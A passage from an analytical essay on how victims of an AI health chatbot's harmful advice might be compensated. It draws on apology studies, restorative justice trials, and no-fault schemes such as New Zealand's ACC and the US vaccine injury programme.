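| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% | 2.35 | 3.30 |
| Sympathy and admission of fault | 73% | 14% | 14% | 3.55 | 4.18 |

When the cyclist only expressed sympathy, many people were unsure what to do, and they rated her about as badly as if she had said nothing. When she admitted fault, they were less angry with her, thought she felt more regret, and considered the same amount of money better compensation for the same broken arm.

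Participants in all three groups rated the cyclist's responsibility at about 4.5 out of 5, so they knew she was to blame without being told. They learned from the admission that she knew it too. This is good evidence that an admission can be worth something beyond the facts it contains. Some of its value may still come from safety, because participants also expected a cyclist who admitted fault to be more careful.

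The settlement results are less certain than the percentages suggest, because each row of the table represents only about 20 people and the increase in acceptance from 52% to 73% falls just short of statistical significance. Robbennolt also made a larger comparison, between apologies that expressed sympathy and apologies that admitted fault, among 124 participants who had read different legal rules about apologies. The type of apology made no reliable difference to whether people accepted the offer, but it did affect what they thought of the cyclist. In her later survey of more than 550 people about another imaginary injury case, apologies generally reduced how much money they demanded, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

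A more discouraging study of medical errors, *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits* (Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025), used ten real complaints about medical care from Reddit, edited so that each was about the writer's mother or father. Some versions had an added sentence in which the doctor or nurse expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to put things right. In two experiments with 1,115 people, none of these sentences affected whether participants wanted to sue, and the physical and emotional damage mattered far more.

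The results may differ because Robbennolt's participants already had an offer, whereas these participants were deciding whether to sue at all. A single written sentence in a story about someone else's parent is also very different from a doctor sitting down with a family, though it closely resembles what a technology company might send by email.

Neither experiment gives a careful company a reason to falsely admit fault. If it confessed to carelessness because people respond better to confessions, it would be deceiving the daughter.

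### Laws that protect apologies

To encourage doctors to apologise, many American states have passed laws that prevent patients from using an apology as evidence in court. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy. Critics argue that an apology without legal risk means little, but Robbennolt's participants did not treat protected apologies as less sincere or less adequate.

Researchers disagree about how apology laws affect litigation. The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found in 2011 that disputes settled faster after states passed them, and that payments fell in cases with severe injuries. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) that, for doctors who do not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment, but that they made no substantial difference for surgeons.

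Ho and Liu used a federal register of malpractice payments, which leaves out claims that ended without payment. McMichael and colleagues had every malpractice claim, paid or not, against 90% of the doctors in one specialty. An apology law could speed up the settlement of strong claims, as Ho and Liu found, and also prompt people to bring new claims, some of which the register would miss. The difference in records does not explain the conflicting findings on payments. Those may differ because one study covers many kinds of doctor and the other a single specialty.

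McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology can alert patients to an error they did not know about. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can now look for other evidence. Suppose that doctors injure 100 patients through error, only 20 of them realise it, and half of those 20 sue. There are then 10 lawsuits. If the doctors instead apologise to all 100, and the apology lowers the chance that a patient who knows about the error will sue from a half to a quarter, there are 25 lawsuits. If 50 patients had known from the start, as might happen after surgery, there would have been 25 lawsuits with or without the apologies.

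The 15 extra lawsuits cost a hospital's insurer money, but they may benefit patients, since people who did not know a doctor had wronged them can now do something about it. We therefore cannot judge apologies' value to injured people by whether they reduce litigation.

We can also learn little about disclosure programmes from the laws, because a state can protect people who say "sorry" without requiring anyone to investigate, explain or pay. Kachalia and colleagues warn that Michigan's results may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation.

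### When the error involves an AI system

Assame and colleagues found no empirical research on how AI affects patients' decisions to claim against the NHS. To judge how a disclosure programme would work after an AI error, we have to work out which of its steps depend on explaining the system's output.

Finding the error is difficult for a different reason. Michigan's hospitals relied on people to report incidents, and annual reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. The chatbot company has no staff at the bedside. It may have a record of the conversation, but it won't know that the man died unless the daughter writes to it. In a hospital that uses AI, staff would notice the injury but might not realise that the software had contributed to it.

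Once the company knows, it can tell her straight away that its chatbot gave dangerous advice. Nobody needs to understand how the network works to see that a confused man with a fever and fast breathing should have gone to hospital.

The lack of an explanation does the most damage in the investigation. The patients in Gallagher's focus groups wanted to know why the error happened, and the company may be unable to say why the network produced that reply. It can still give the account of its own decisions that Kiener thinks it owes. If the daughter mainly wants to know whether people took her father's safety seriously, that account matters more than an explanation of the reply.

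If the company has kept the same version of the chatbot, it can also enter the father's messages another 100 times to estimate how often the chatbot tells him to stay at home, even without understanding why it does. If it does so 70 times, ordinary testing should have revealed the problem. If it does so once, the company may have had little chance of finding it. Knowing this would help the daughter judge the company.

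Asking the chatbot for the missing explanation would be a mistake. It would probably produce a fluent account of why it had advised him to stay at home, but this would be newly generated text, not a record of what caused the earlier reply. Giving it to the daughter as a finding could mislead her more than admitting that nobody knows.

To decide next whether the care fell short, the company needs a standard more than an explanation. If it holds the chatbot to the standard of a competent telephone nurse, the advice was clearly substandard, and under a hospital's rules the family would get an apology and an offer of compensation. If it asks only whether its own staff acted reasonably, and they did, it would explain what happened and pay nothing. Hospitals rarely face this choice, because they are usually judging the conduct of the person who gave the advice. A company that wanted to avoid paying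 would prefer the second standard, so the company should not choose the standard itself.

Explaining and admitting an error is harder still when a hospital uses another company's AI. Michigan's hospitals employed most of their doctors, owned their insurer and usually settled claims in the institution's name, so one organisation could investigate, admit the error and pay. When the AI comes from another company, the hospital knows what happened to the patient and the developer knows how it tested the system. Each can save money by blaming the other. Unless their contract requires them to share records and agree on who will offer compensation, the patient may hear two incomplete explanations and no admission.

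A chatbot can easily produce an apology containing everything Robbennolt's cyclist said. But the cyclist's words worked because participants took them as a sign that she regretted what she had done and accepted responsibility. A daughter who doesn't believe a chatbot can regret anything has no reason to take its words that way. The sentences Arbel-Groissman and colleagues tested had no effect on people's wish to sue, even though they supposedly came from human staff, so an automatic message seems unlikely to do better.

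An apology from the company is more likely to work, but it matters who makes it. Patients wanted the doctor in charge to listen to them, and the closest equivalent here is someone who helped decide to release the chatbot. That person can answer the daughter's questions about the decision and, if it was a bad one, admit it.

Finally, she will probably want to know what has changed. A hospital that finds a misleading drug label can replace it and show the patient the new one. A company that does not know why its chatbot missed her father's symptoms cannot honestly promise that it has removed the cause. But it can retrain the chatbot, test it on many descriptions of sepsis, and tell her how many it missed before and after the retraining.

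## Meetings between victims and those responsible

In a disclosure programme, the hospital investigates, decides what it owes and tells the patient. Restorative justice gives the harmed person a larger role, because victims and those responsible discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it. Researchers have mostly tested one version, the restorative justice conference, in which a crime victim meets the offender face to face, usually with family or friends on both sides. If the daughter could have such a meeting with someone from the chatbot company, she could tell them what her father's death has done to her and have a say in what the company does about it.

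### How a conference works

*Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual procedure, in which a trained facilitator, most often a police officer, organises and leads the meeting.

1. The facilitator talks to the offender and the victim separately, explains what will happen and asks whether they want to take part.
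2. The facilitator invites other people the crime affected, such as relatives and friends, and picks a time that suits the victim.
3. Everyone sits in a circle in a private room, and the facilitator introduces each person by their connection to the crime.
4. The offender speaks first and describes the crime.
5. The victim and the others describe the harm it caused.
6. Everyone, including the offender, suggests how to repair the harm. The facilitator writes down what they agree, and the offender signs it while the others have refreshments.
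7. The facilitator files the agreement with a court, a police unit or another body that can press the offender to keep it.

*Twelve experiments in restorative justice* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2015) adds that a meeting typically lasts one to three hours and may involve shouting and tears. In one London case, a robber had put a taxi driver in hospital for over a week. The robber reluctantly agreed to meet the driver, and spent most of the meeting weeping and saying he had not meant to hurt the driver so badly.

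The victim only has to be willing to come to a conference, but the offender must first accept responsibility, which Sherman and colleagues describe as agreeing to "decline to deny" the crime. This need not be a formal admission of guilt, although the adults in the English trials had already pleaded guilty or been sentenced. If the offender hasn't accepted responsibility, the victim might have to sit through an argument about whether the offender did anything wrong, so a conference is a poor way to find out who was at fault.

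### What the trials found

Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials, two in Canberra, seven in England and one in Indianapolis. In each trial, the cases that organisers tried to bring to a conference were chosen at random. The crimes included burglary, robbery and assault, and researchers interviewed 734 victims. In Canberra the conference replaced prosecution, while for adults in England it was held in addition to the ordinary court process. The table gives the main results for victims.

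| What victims reported | Trials | Conference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the authorities handled the case | Canberra | 60% | 46% |
| | England, all seven | 72% | 60% |
| | Indianapolis | 92% | 68% |
| Received an apology | Canberra | 72% | 19% |
| | London burglary | 96% | 7% |
| | London robbery | 100% | 14% |
| Received an apology they thought sincere | London burglary | 57% | 7% |
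| | London robbery | 79% | 11% |
| Would harm the offender, or wanted to | Canberra violence | 9% | 45% |
| | Canberra property crime | 6% | 9% |
| | London burglary | 0% | 5% |
| | London robbery | 3% | 14% |

Almost 90% of the Canberra victims wanted an apology, but few got one from an offender who went to court. Most victims in the London conference groups believed the offenders' apologies. That is more impressive than the apologies themselves, since offenders can be expected to apologise when they are sitting opposite the victim and everyone is waiting for it.

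Compensation does not explain these results. In Canberra, only 16% of the victims who wanted money received any when their case went to a conference, compared with 12% when it went to court. A few others accepted work or some other benefit instead.

Victims of violence in Canberra were far less likely to say they would harm the offender if they had the chance. The four trials that measured victims' wish for revenge are probably the same four that McGaughey and colleagues relied on in their review of the subject, so the two reviews should not count as separate evidence.

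The London researchers also measured victims' symptoms of post-traumatic stress after burglaries and robberies. Victims in the conference group had milder symptoms soon after their cases ended and six months later, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis of 192 victims by the same researchers, 49% fewer people in the conference group had symptoms at a clinical level, a statistically significant difference. Nobody had measured symptoms before the conferences, so the groups may have differed from the start. Sherman and colleagues report that in Canberra the crime still had less emotional impact on victims in the conference group ten years after the arrest.

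Some of this benefit may come from feeling safer. Only 5% of the conference victims in Canberra expected the offender to do the same to them again, compared with 18% of the court victims. A woman who meets her burglar and finds him ashamed and ordinary may stop lying awake listening for him. The daughter is not afraid that the company will harm her again, so a meeting could not relieve her in that way. She could still gain from being heard and receiving an apology, but the trials do not show how much of the improvement came from these alone.

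An earlier review of a wider range of programmes, Latimer, Dowden and Muise's *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices* (2005), also found that victims were more satisfied. It combined 22 studies of 35 programmes. Victims were more satisfied than a comparison group in 12 of the 13 programmes that measured this. The average difference was about as large as if 60% of victims in the programmes were satisfied, compared with 41% in the comparison group. But only eight of the 35 programmes used conferences. The rest used mediation, in which a mediator controls more of the discussion, the focus is often on repayment, and the two sides may never meet.

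More recent reviews also found benefits for victims. *The Psychological Impact of Restorative Justice Practices on Victims of Crimes* (Nascimento, Andrade and de Castro Rodrigues, 2022) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that restorative practices have a positive psychological impact on victims, some of which lasts. *Research shows modest advantages for restorative justice* (Rehman) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis of 27 studies, which found that victims were more satisfied but had too little good research to draw many other conclusions.

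### Who agrees to meet

People who agree to a conference may differ from those who refuse, and this can make an ineffective programme look effective. Latimer and colleagues cite a programme for young offenders in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where 20% of participants reoffended, compared with 35% of a comparison group and 48% of those who refused to take part. More than half of the cases assigned to a conference never had one, so participants and refusers together reoffended about as often as the comparison group. The programme probably had no effect on reoffending, and the participants were probably less likely to reoffend from the start.

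Victims who choose to meet their attackers may also differ from those who don't. Someone who feels ready for a meeting might have recovered sooner than other victims even without it.

The English trials dealt with this by asking for consent before assigning cases at random. In London, a police officer visited the offender, often in prison. If he agreed, the officer offered the victim a 50% chance of meeting him. If the victim agreed too, the officer telephoned a researcher in Philadelphia, whose computer randomly assigned the case either to a conference or to a comparison group without one. Everyone in both groups had agreed to meet, so willingness cannot explain the difference between them.

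The researchers also kept victims in the conference group if their conference fell through. Dropping them would have removed victims of unreliable offenders from that group but not from the comparison group. This choice probably understates the benefit of attending. In Canberra, 70% of victims who attended a conference were satisfied, compared with 60% of all victims in the conference group.

These results don't cover people who would refuse to meet. In the London burglary trial, the police contacted 393 offenders, of whom 301 agreed to take part. They then contacted the victims in 284 cases, and 169 of those cases, or 60%, went into the draw. In a trial with violent offenders in prison, the figure was 38%. Those who refused might have benefited, or might have been right that a meeting would hurt them. These trials are therefore no reason to press the daughter to meet the company if she does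 not want to.

Asking for consent before the draw also creates a problem. Victims in the English comparison groups had agreed to a meeting and then heard that they would not get one, so some of their dissatisfaction may have been disappointment. Sherman and colleagues say that officers in Canberra approached victims only after the draw, and only if their case was due for a conference. That conflicts with the 2013 review, which was supposed to include only trials that obtained consent first. If Sherman and colleagues are right, victims in the Canberra comparison group had not been offered a meeting, yet the gap in satisfaction was about as large as in England (14 percentage points against 12). In that case, disappointment is unlikely to explain much of the English result.

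About 90% of the Canberra victims agreed to a conference, perhaps because officers asked them when, not whether, they would like to meet the offender. Asking that way makes it harder to say no.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Canberra police referred only about one in nine eligible cases to the trials, and nobody knows how they chose. In London, researchers interviewed victims in 59% of the conference cases they could have followed up but only 42% of the comparison cases, and the missing victims may have felt differently. The draw assigned cases or offenders, not victims, which is why Strang and colleagues call the evidence on victims only "quasi-experimental". Still, the gaps in apologies and in the wish for revenge after violence are so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain them entirely. The smaller differences in satisfaction are less certain. *Effectiveness of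 Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice* (2017), a review of programmes for young offenders, found smaller effects on delinquency in studies with random assignment, as one would expect if selection had inflated the effects in the others.

### Victims who came out worse

A process can raise average satisfaction and still hurt some victims. In Canberra, 20% of the conference group were dissatisfied with how the authorities had handled their case, compared with 21% of the court group. The conferences may mainly have helped people who would otherwise have felt neutral. Or they may have helped some victims who would have been dissatisfied with court, while upsetting a similar number of others. Among victims of violence, 24% of the conference group were angry about their treatment, compared with 39% of the court group.

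Victims who expected a conference that never took place were among the most dissatisfied. This happened to 23% of the Canberra victims in the conference group. Some constables never tried to arrange a meeting, and when an offender failed to turn up, the police often dropped the conference and sent the case to court. In the English trials, full-time specialists ran most of the conferences, and the police would find a missing offender and set a new date.

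Victims can also feel let down afterwards. Latimer and colleagues cite a New Zealand study in which victims' most common complaint was that they had not received the repayment they were due. In their own analysis, only one programme left victims less satisfied than the comparison group. It took place after sentencing, but a single result cannot show that the timing was the cause.

Much of the known harm therefore came from organisers and offenders who did not keep their promises. Better administration could prevent that, but it would not help victims who found the meeting itself unbearable, and there is little evidence from the trials on how many did.

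### Whether a company can take part

The offenders in these trials were all individuals. According to *Restorative justice approaches in the workplace*, restorative justice has developed mainly in criminal justice and schools, and less in organisations. Institutions have begun to use it for larger wrongs, as in the programme for British sub-postmasters whom the Post Office wrongly accused because of faulty accounting software. The meetings that hospitals hold in disclosure programmes are also close to what the daughter would need.

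Another Canberra trial suggests what may go wrong. It dealt with young people who had shoplifted from large stores, and store detectives attended the conferences in place of a personal victim. Strang and colleagues left this trial out of their review because the offenders did not face anyone who had suffered from the theft. They report that conferences without a personal victim seemed shorter and less emotional, and that offenders showed less remorse. In the daughter's case, the company would be the responsible party instead of the victim, and the person who had suffered would be there. But an employee who had no part in the decision to release the chatbot might be as detached as a store detective, and the daughter would probably notice that detachment.

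A company's reasons for attending also differ from an offender's. Young offenders in Canberra could avoid prosecution and a criminal record by attending. Many of the English offenders were waiting to be sentenced. The chatbot company may face only the daughter's lawsuit, and its lawyers will probably tell it to say nothing that could help her win.

### A proposal for AI harms

*Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025) argues that restorative justice should become part of how the law deals with AI. Canato starts from the responsibility gap, which often prevents criminal courts from finding an individual guilty beyond reasonable doubt. Canato would keep criminal punishment for clear personal fault and make companies strictly liable, outside criminal law, when they break technical or safety standards. Victims, developers, companies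 and regulators would then meet to discuss the harm. Victims might get an explanation, a public apology and a commitment to reform.

Canato would also use these meetings in cases of what lawyers call "permitted risk", where harm occurs even though everyone followed good practice, as with the careful version of the chatbot company.

Some of what Canato hopes for, such as better risk management and less biased training data, would benefit future users. If the meetings made no difference to future safety, the case for them would depend on what victims gain from being heard and from receiving an explanation and an apology. The trials support this part of the proposal better than the rest.

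In an ordinary conference, as in the trials, the offender accepts responsibility before the meeting. Canato instead expects dialogue to uncover the causes of an AI error and to divide responsibility precisely among those involved. If a developer, a hospital and a regulator were still disputing fault when they met the daughter, she would have to watch them blame one another. An independent investigation should come first, and each organisation should tell her in advance what responsibility it accepts.

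Strict liability could make it easier for a company to admit that its managers were careless. If it has to pay because it broke a safety standard, it gains less by denying their carelessness. It might still fear punitive damages or harm to its reputation, so a court or regulator may have to give it a reason to meet the victims, as the threat of prosecution did in Canberra.

A company that did nothing wrong can agree not to dispute the facts, but it cannot honestly admit fault. If Kiener is right that blameless people can owe an answer, not disputing the facts is enough for an honest meeting. However, the apologies in the trials came from people who had committed crimes, so their effect on victims is weak evidence about what a blameless developer could achieve.

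### Who would speak for the company

Canato does not say who should represent a developer. As with an apology, the daughter needs to hear from someone who helped decide to release the chatbot. She also needs someone who can commit the company to whatever is agreed at the meeting. These may be different people, since an engineer who took part in the decision may lack that authority, and a new chief executive would have had no part in the decision.

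In the careless version of the case, the best choice would probably be the manager who approved the release, together with a director who has the board's authority to admit fault and make promises. The manager would speak first and say what the company knew about missed emergencies and why it went ahead. If the manager has left, the company could invite them back but could not make them come, and an unwilling manager would be no use anyway. A successor can read out the records and apologise for the company, but cannot give her a first-hand account of the thinking behind the decision, because they were not there.

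A lawyer could advise the company beforehand but should not speak for it, since a lawyer's job is to limit what the company admits. The daughter could bring relatives or friends, as victims did in the trials. She might also want her own adviser, because the company knows far more than she does. The facilitator should not work for the company, and someone outside it should check that it does what it agreed to.

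### When thousands of people are harmed

A popular chatbot could give the same bad advice to many people. Suppose the advice contributed to 5,000 deaths, and every family wanted to meet the manager who approved the release. If the manager attended two three-hour meetings a day, 220 days a year, the last family would wait more than 11 years. By then the manager would have told the same story thousands of times and would find it hard to sound sincere.

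If the manager met 20 families at a time, the number of conferences would fall to 250, but each family would have about nine minutes of a three-hour meeting, even if the manager said nothing. The company could send other employees instead, but most of them would have had no part in the decision.

Dividing the conference into parts may work better. The explanation of why the company released the chatbot is largely the same for every family, so the manager could give it once, in public, and answer questions from people the families have chosen. Each family's loss is different, so families who want to describe theirs could do so later in small meetings with senior staff who have the authority to respond. The company could agree on common payment terms with all the families and leave room for individual requests, such as a letter about the person who died.

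Meetings over AI harms may not work as well as the conferences in the trials. Strang and colleagues warn that their results do not support quick versions of restorative justice, such as an apology that police arrange on the street just after a crime. A 20-minute video call with a customer relations team would differ at least as much from the conferences they tested.

A company should therefore offer only as many meetings as it can hold. If it promises one to all 5,000 families and holds only 500, the other 4,500 will be in the same position as the Canberra victims whose conferences never took place.

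## Compensation without finding fault

A company whose chatbot contributed to 5,000 deaths could never give every bereaved family a proper meeting, but it could pay all of them. Under ordinary negligence law, each family would first have to prove that somebody was careless. Under no-fault compensation, a fund or insurer instead pays the injured person without deciding whether anyone did wrong.

For decades, several countries have compensated people for accidents or medical injuries without having to find fault. Someone still has to decide which injuries qualify, what caused them and who should pay, which takes time and money. Whether these schemes make people safer is a separate question from how well they compensate the injured.

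### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand's scheme dates from 1974 and covers accidental injuries of all kinds, whether on the road, at work or in hospital. A state body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), runs it. With a few exceptions, people cannot sue over injuries the scheme covers.

ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) explains that motor vehicle owners, employers and workers pay levies into the scheme, and the government adds money from taxes. According to ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2025* (2025), levies cover injuries from medical treatment when the patient is earning, and the government covers the rest.

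According to ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2025), a letter answering a request for data, a patient must show that she suffered a personal injury with a clear causal link to treatment that a registered health professional gave or directed. The injury must also not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment, as a surgical scar would be. A nerve that the surgeon cut by accident might qualify. The patient does not have to work out whom to accuse. ACC's staff gather the evidence and send her a written decision, which she can appeal.

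In the year to June 2025, ACC decided 23,838 claims for treatment injuries and accepted 74.5% of them. In 2005/06, the first year of the current rules, it decided 3,601 and accepted 57%. Payments reached NZ$412 million in 2024/25, nearly two-thirds of it for rehabilitation and treatment and the rest for compensation. Holm and colleagues say that projected cost is the most common reason governments don't introduce no-fault schemes, and growth on this scale makes the governments' caution understandable.

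The daughter in the chatbot case would probably get nothing under these rules. A chatbot is not a registered health professional, and her father died of an illness the chatbot failed to recognise. She might still be able to sue, since the bar on lawsuits applies only to injuries the scheme covers. A country that wanted to cover AI products sold directly to the public would have to rewrite the definition of treatment.

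### The American vaccine programme

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after a surge of lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise prices. Manufacturers pay a tax on every dose into a trust fund. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that the fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. The fund earned more that year from its investments ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million).

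The process is more like a court case than New Zealand's. Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The injured person files a petition against the government, with medical records, in the US Court of Federal Claims.
2. Government medical staff review the records, and government lawyers state whether they accept the claim.
3. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides whether the petitioner qualifies.
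4. If she does, the special master decides how much the fund owes her.

The petitioner can qualify in two ways. The easier way is to match an entry in an official table, which lists the injuries for each type of vaccine and the period within which the first symptom must appear. If her case matches, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. Otherwise she has to offer a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between the vaccination and the injury. Either way, she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

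The awards cover medical expenses and lost wages. HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs the programme, also lists up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. The fund pays the claimant's lawyer separately, usually even if the claim fails, and the lawyer may not take a share of the award.

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) records 1,307 decisions in the 2025 financial year, 1,049 (80%) of them in the petitioner's favour. Over the programme's whole history, about half of decisions have gone the petitioner's way, but that total includes thousands of dismissed claims that vaccines had caused autism.

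The government often pays without conceding that the vaccine caused the injury. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counts 1,452 compensated cases between June 2024 and November 2025. The government conceded 592 of them, and most of the others ended in settlements. So a petitioner may receive compensation without an official finding on whether the vaccine injured her.

Congress asked for decisions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. People must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000, though they can withdraw if 240 days pass without a decision. Some lawyers file only to withdraw. One had withdrawn about 320 cases so that the clients could sue over Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. So the programme delays lawsuits and discourages some, but it has not ended them.

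### Sweden's test of avoidable injury

Sweden's patient insurance uses a test that comes closer to fault. A patient generally qualifies if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. A reasonably careful doctor can fall short of that standard, as when a junior doctor misses a rare condition that a specialist would have recognised.

Sweden's regional councils, which run most of the country's health care, maintain the insurance. Health staff help patients with well over half of the claims. Patients may also sue, but hardly anyone does. Around 2010, about 44% of claims succeeded, and the average award was only about $20,000. Sweden's health and welfare systems already cover much of what an injured American would need damages for.

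The specialist test would suit the chatbot well if a scheme covered it. An experienced doctor would have sent the daughter's father to hospital, so his family could qualify without anyone having to examine how the company had tested its product.

### Following 100 dollars

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) gives the most detailed account of litigation. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. Of the claims that involved an error, 73% led to a payment, compared with 28% of those that did not. But one claim in six involved an error and led to no payment. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and a third took six years or more.

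Studdert and colleagues found that for every dollar of compensation, the two sides spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other overheads. Some of that came out of the compensation itself, because American patients usually pay their lawyers a share of what they win. The insurers spent $376.5 million on compensation and $72.6 million on their own defence, or $449.1 million in total. If the patients' lawyers took the standard 35%, or $131.8 million, the patients kept $244.7 million, which is $54.50 of every $100 the insurers spent.

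The vaccine programme's fund paid out $206.6 million in the 2025 financial year. Injured people and their families received $142.9 million, and lawyers' fees and costs took the other $63.8 million. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) also approved $15.2 million for HRSA's administrative expenses. By the same calculation, with those expenses included, at most $64.40 of every $100 reached injured people and their families. The true figure is lower, because the court and the Justice Department had costs too.

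In New Zealand, handling claims cost 12.7% of the amount paid on them in 2013/14, so $88.70 of every $100 spent went to injured people or their care. In Sweden, overheads took about $17 of every $100 around 2010.

| Where each $100 goes | American malpractice claims | US vaccine programme, 2025 | New Zealand, 2013/14 | Sweden, around 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injured person | $54.50 | At most $64.40 | $88.70 | About $83 |
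| The injured person's lawyers | $29.30 | At most $28.70 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Defence or administration | $16.20 | At least $6.90 | $11.30 | About $17 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. The New Zealand column covers the whole accident scheme, including simple injuries that cost little to assess, and much of the injured person's share goes to services. The malpractice claims closed between 1984 and 2004, and their costs exclude what taxpayers spent on the courts. Still, the gap between New Zealand's scheme and American litigation is too large for these differences to explain easily.

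The vaccine programme's result is less impressive, and may be worse than the table suggests. KFF puts the trust fund's total expenses for 2025 at $314 million, but the fund got back $63 million in refunds of money from that year and earlier ones. If the programme cost the remaining $251 million, petitioners received about $57 of every $100 spent, barely more than malpractice patients did.

Petitioners' share of what the fund paid out, before administrative expenses, fell from 90% in 2014 to 69% in 2025. Over the same period the average award fell from about $554,000 to $138,000, probably because the government had expanded the table to include shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. These injuries are common and relatively mild, but a lawyer may need almost as many hours to document one as to document a much more serious injury. The average legal bill in a successful case rose from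 about $33,000 to $44,000.

A fund for AI harms could still be expensive even if nobody argues about fault. New Zealand keeps costs down by having its own staff collect the evidence and decide most claims without lawyers. If a fund invited both sides to argue about causation, lawyers could cost nearly as much as they do in a court case.

The share that reaches injured people also doesn't measure whether they get enough. The successful malpractice claimants received $485,000 on average before paying their lawyers, though the typical payment was less than half that. A daughter who could prove carelessness might get much more in court than a fixed $250,000 from a fund, but she would do far better with the fund if she couldn't prove it.

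### Making the producer pay without proving carelessness

Strict liability is a compromise between a negligence suit and a fund. The injured person still sues a named producer, but has to prove only that its product was defective and caused the harm.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, takes this approach and expressly covers software. Holm and colleagues point out that under older laws, a court might not have treated software on its own as a product. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to bring, but later withdrew it. People who want to prove that an AI company was careless therefore still depend mainly on national law.

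Extending product liability to software leaves open when software counts as defective. Holm and colleagues imagine two AI systems that each recognise 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer but work differently, so they will probably miss different patients. A patient whom one system missed can show that the other would have caught her cancer, but a patient missed by the second system could say the same of the first. Neither system is worse than the other. Holm and colleagues conclude that strict product liability is unlikely to help patients if a system's errors follow no pattern and are no more frequent than those of similar systems.

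A court could easily find a chatbot defective if it missed half of all emergencies. If the careful company's chatbot missed one in a thousand, the court might decide that it was as safe as people could expect, and the daughter would get nothing. Logue's proposal would cover her in both cases because companies would pay for all physical injuries from AI, but it is much broader than a rule about defective products.

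A strict liability claim is still a lawsuit. Lawyers on both sides would hire experts to argue about the defect and its effects, so the family's share of the money might be closer to the malpractice figure than to New Zealand's.

### Proposals for AI funds

The first proposals to pay for AI injuries from a fund were about doctors' use of AI. Thomas, in *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability (Part II)*, suggested adding a small percentage to the cost of every medical visit that involved an algorithm. Thomas argued that even an excellent algorithm will sometimes be wrong, and that companies would stop developing such products if they had to pay for every mistake.

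Holm and colleagues give an example of why negligence law handles these cases badly. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department asks an AI system about a patient with chest pain. Her hospital has told her that the system is better at diagnosis than the average heart specialist. It reports a 76% chance of one condition, so she treats the patient for that, but he has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. A specialist might have noticed. It seems harsh to call her negligent for following a system that her hospital told her to trust, but if nobody was negligent, the patient receives no compensation.

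In their scheme, the patient would qualify for compensation if the outcome was unexpected and harmful. Nobody would need to show why the system made the error, why the doctor followed it, or whether another doctor or system would have done better. The state, AI developers or both could pay into the fund. The fund could also take over the patient's right to sue and use it to recover its money from a developer whose product was badly designed. The patient would get her money quickly, and organisations that can afford to argue about blame would do so.

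The proposal covers only systems that advise health professionals. Extending it to the chatbot would be awkward because the man's death was not in itself unexpected. People with sepsis sometimes die even with excellent care, so the fund would have to consider what would have happened if he had received good advice.

Sie's proposed fund, modelled on the vaccine programme, is meant to give patients a straightforward way to get compensation without the difficulties of proof they face in court. The vaccine programme does roughly that for petitioners whose injuries appear in its table, but those who have to prove causation may need experts and lawyers, and their claims may take several years.

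A more recent paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), looks at injuries that cross borders. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gives a patient inaccurate information, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is legally unsettled. Tran considers pooled funds, strict liability and insurance as ways to compensate people in such cases, but deliberately does not design an institution. Insurers have begun piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, though these will help least in countries where insurance markets are weak.

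Tran also asks why taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology. Vaccines protect people who never receive them, which gives the public a reason to share the cost of injuries. A health chatbot mainly benefits its users and its owner, so it would be fairer to charge the company, which could pass the cost on.

The charge could be small. Suppose 100 million people use health chatbots, and a fund pays $250,000 for each of 400 deaths a year. Payments to families would total $100 million a year, or $1 per user. The fund would need about $1.13 per user if its overheads matched New Zealand's, and about $1.83 if they matched those of malpractice litigation. Thousands of less serious injuries would raise the bill, as the vaccine programme's experience with shoulder injuries suggests.

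### A table of AI injuries

Most of the vaccine programme's advantage over a lawsuit comes from its table of injuries, and it is hard to write one for products that keep changing. A vaccine stays much the same over millions of doses, so researchers have time to learn what it does. A company may replace its chatbot before anyone has studied the previous version. Thomas recognised this problem but thought a more adaptable table could work, provided the fund also paid for injuries not yet listed.

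The vaccine table changes slowly, which makes it a discouraging model for AI. Its last major revision added shoulder injuries in 2017, two years after the government proposed it. The law requires the government to consult an expert commission and then allow 180 days for public comment. An AI table that changed this slowly would describe outdated products.

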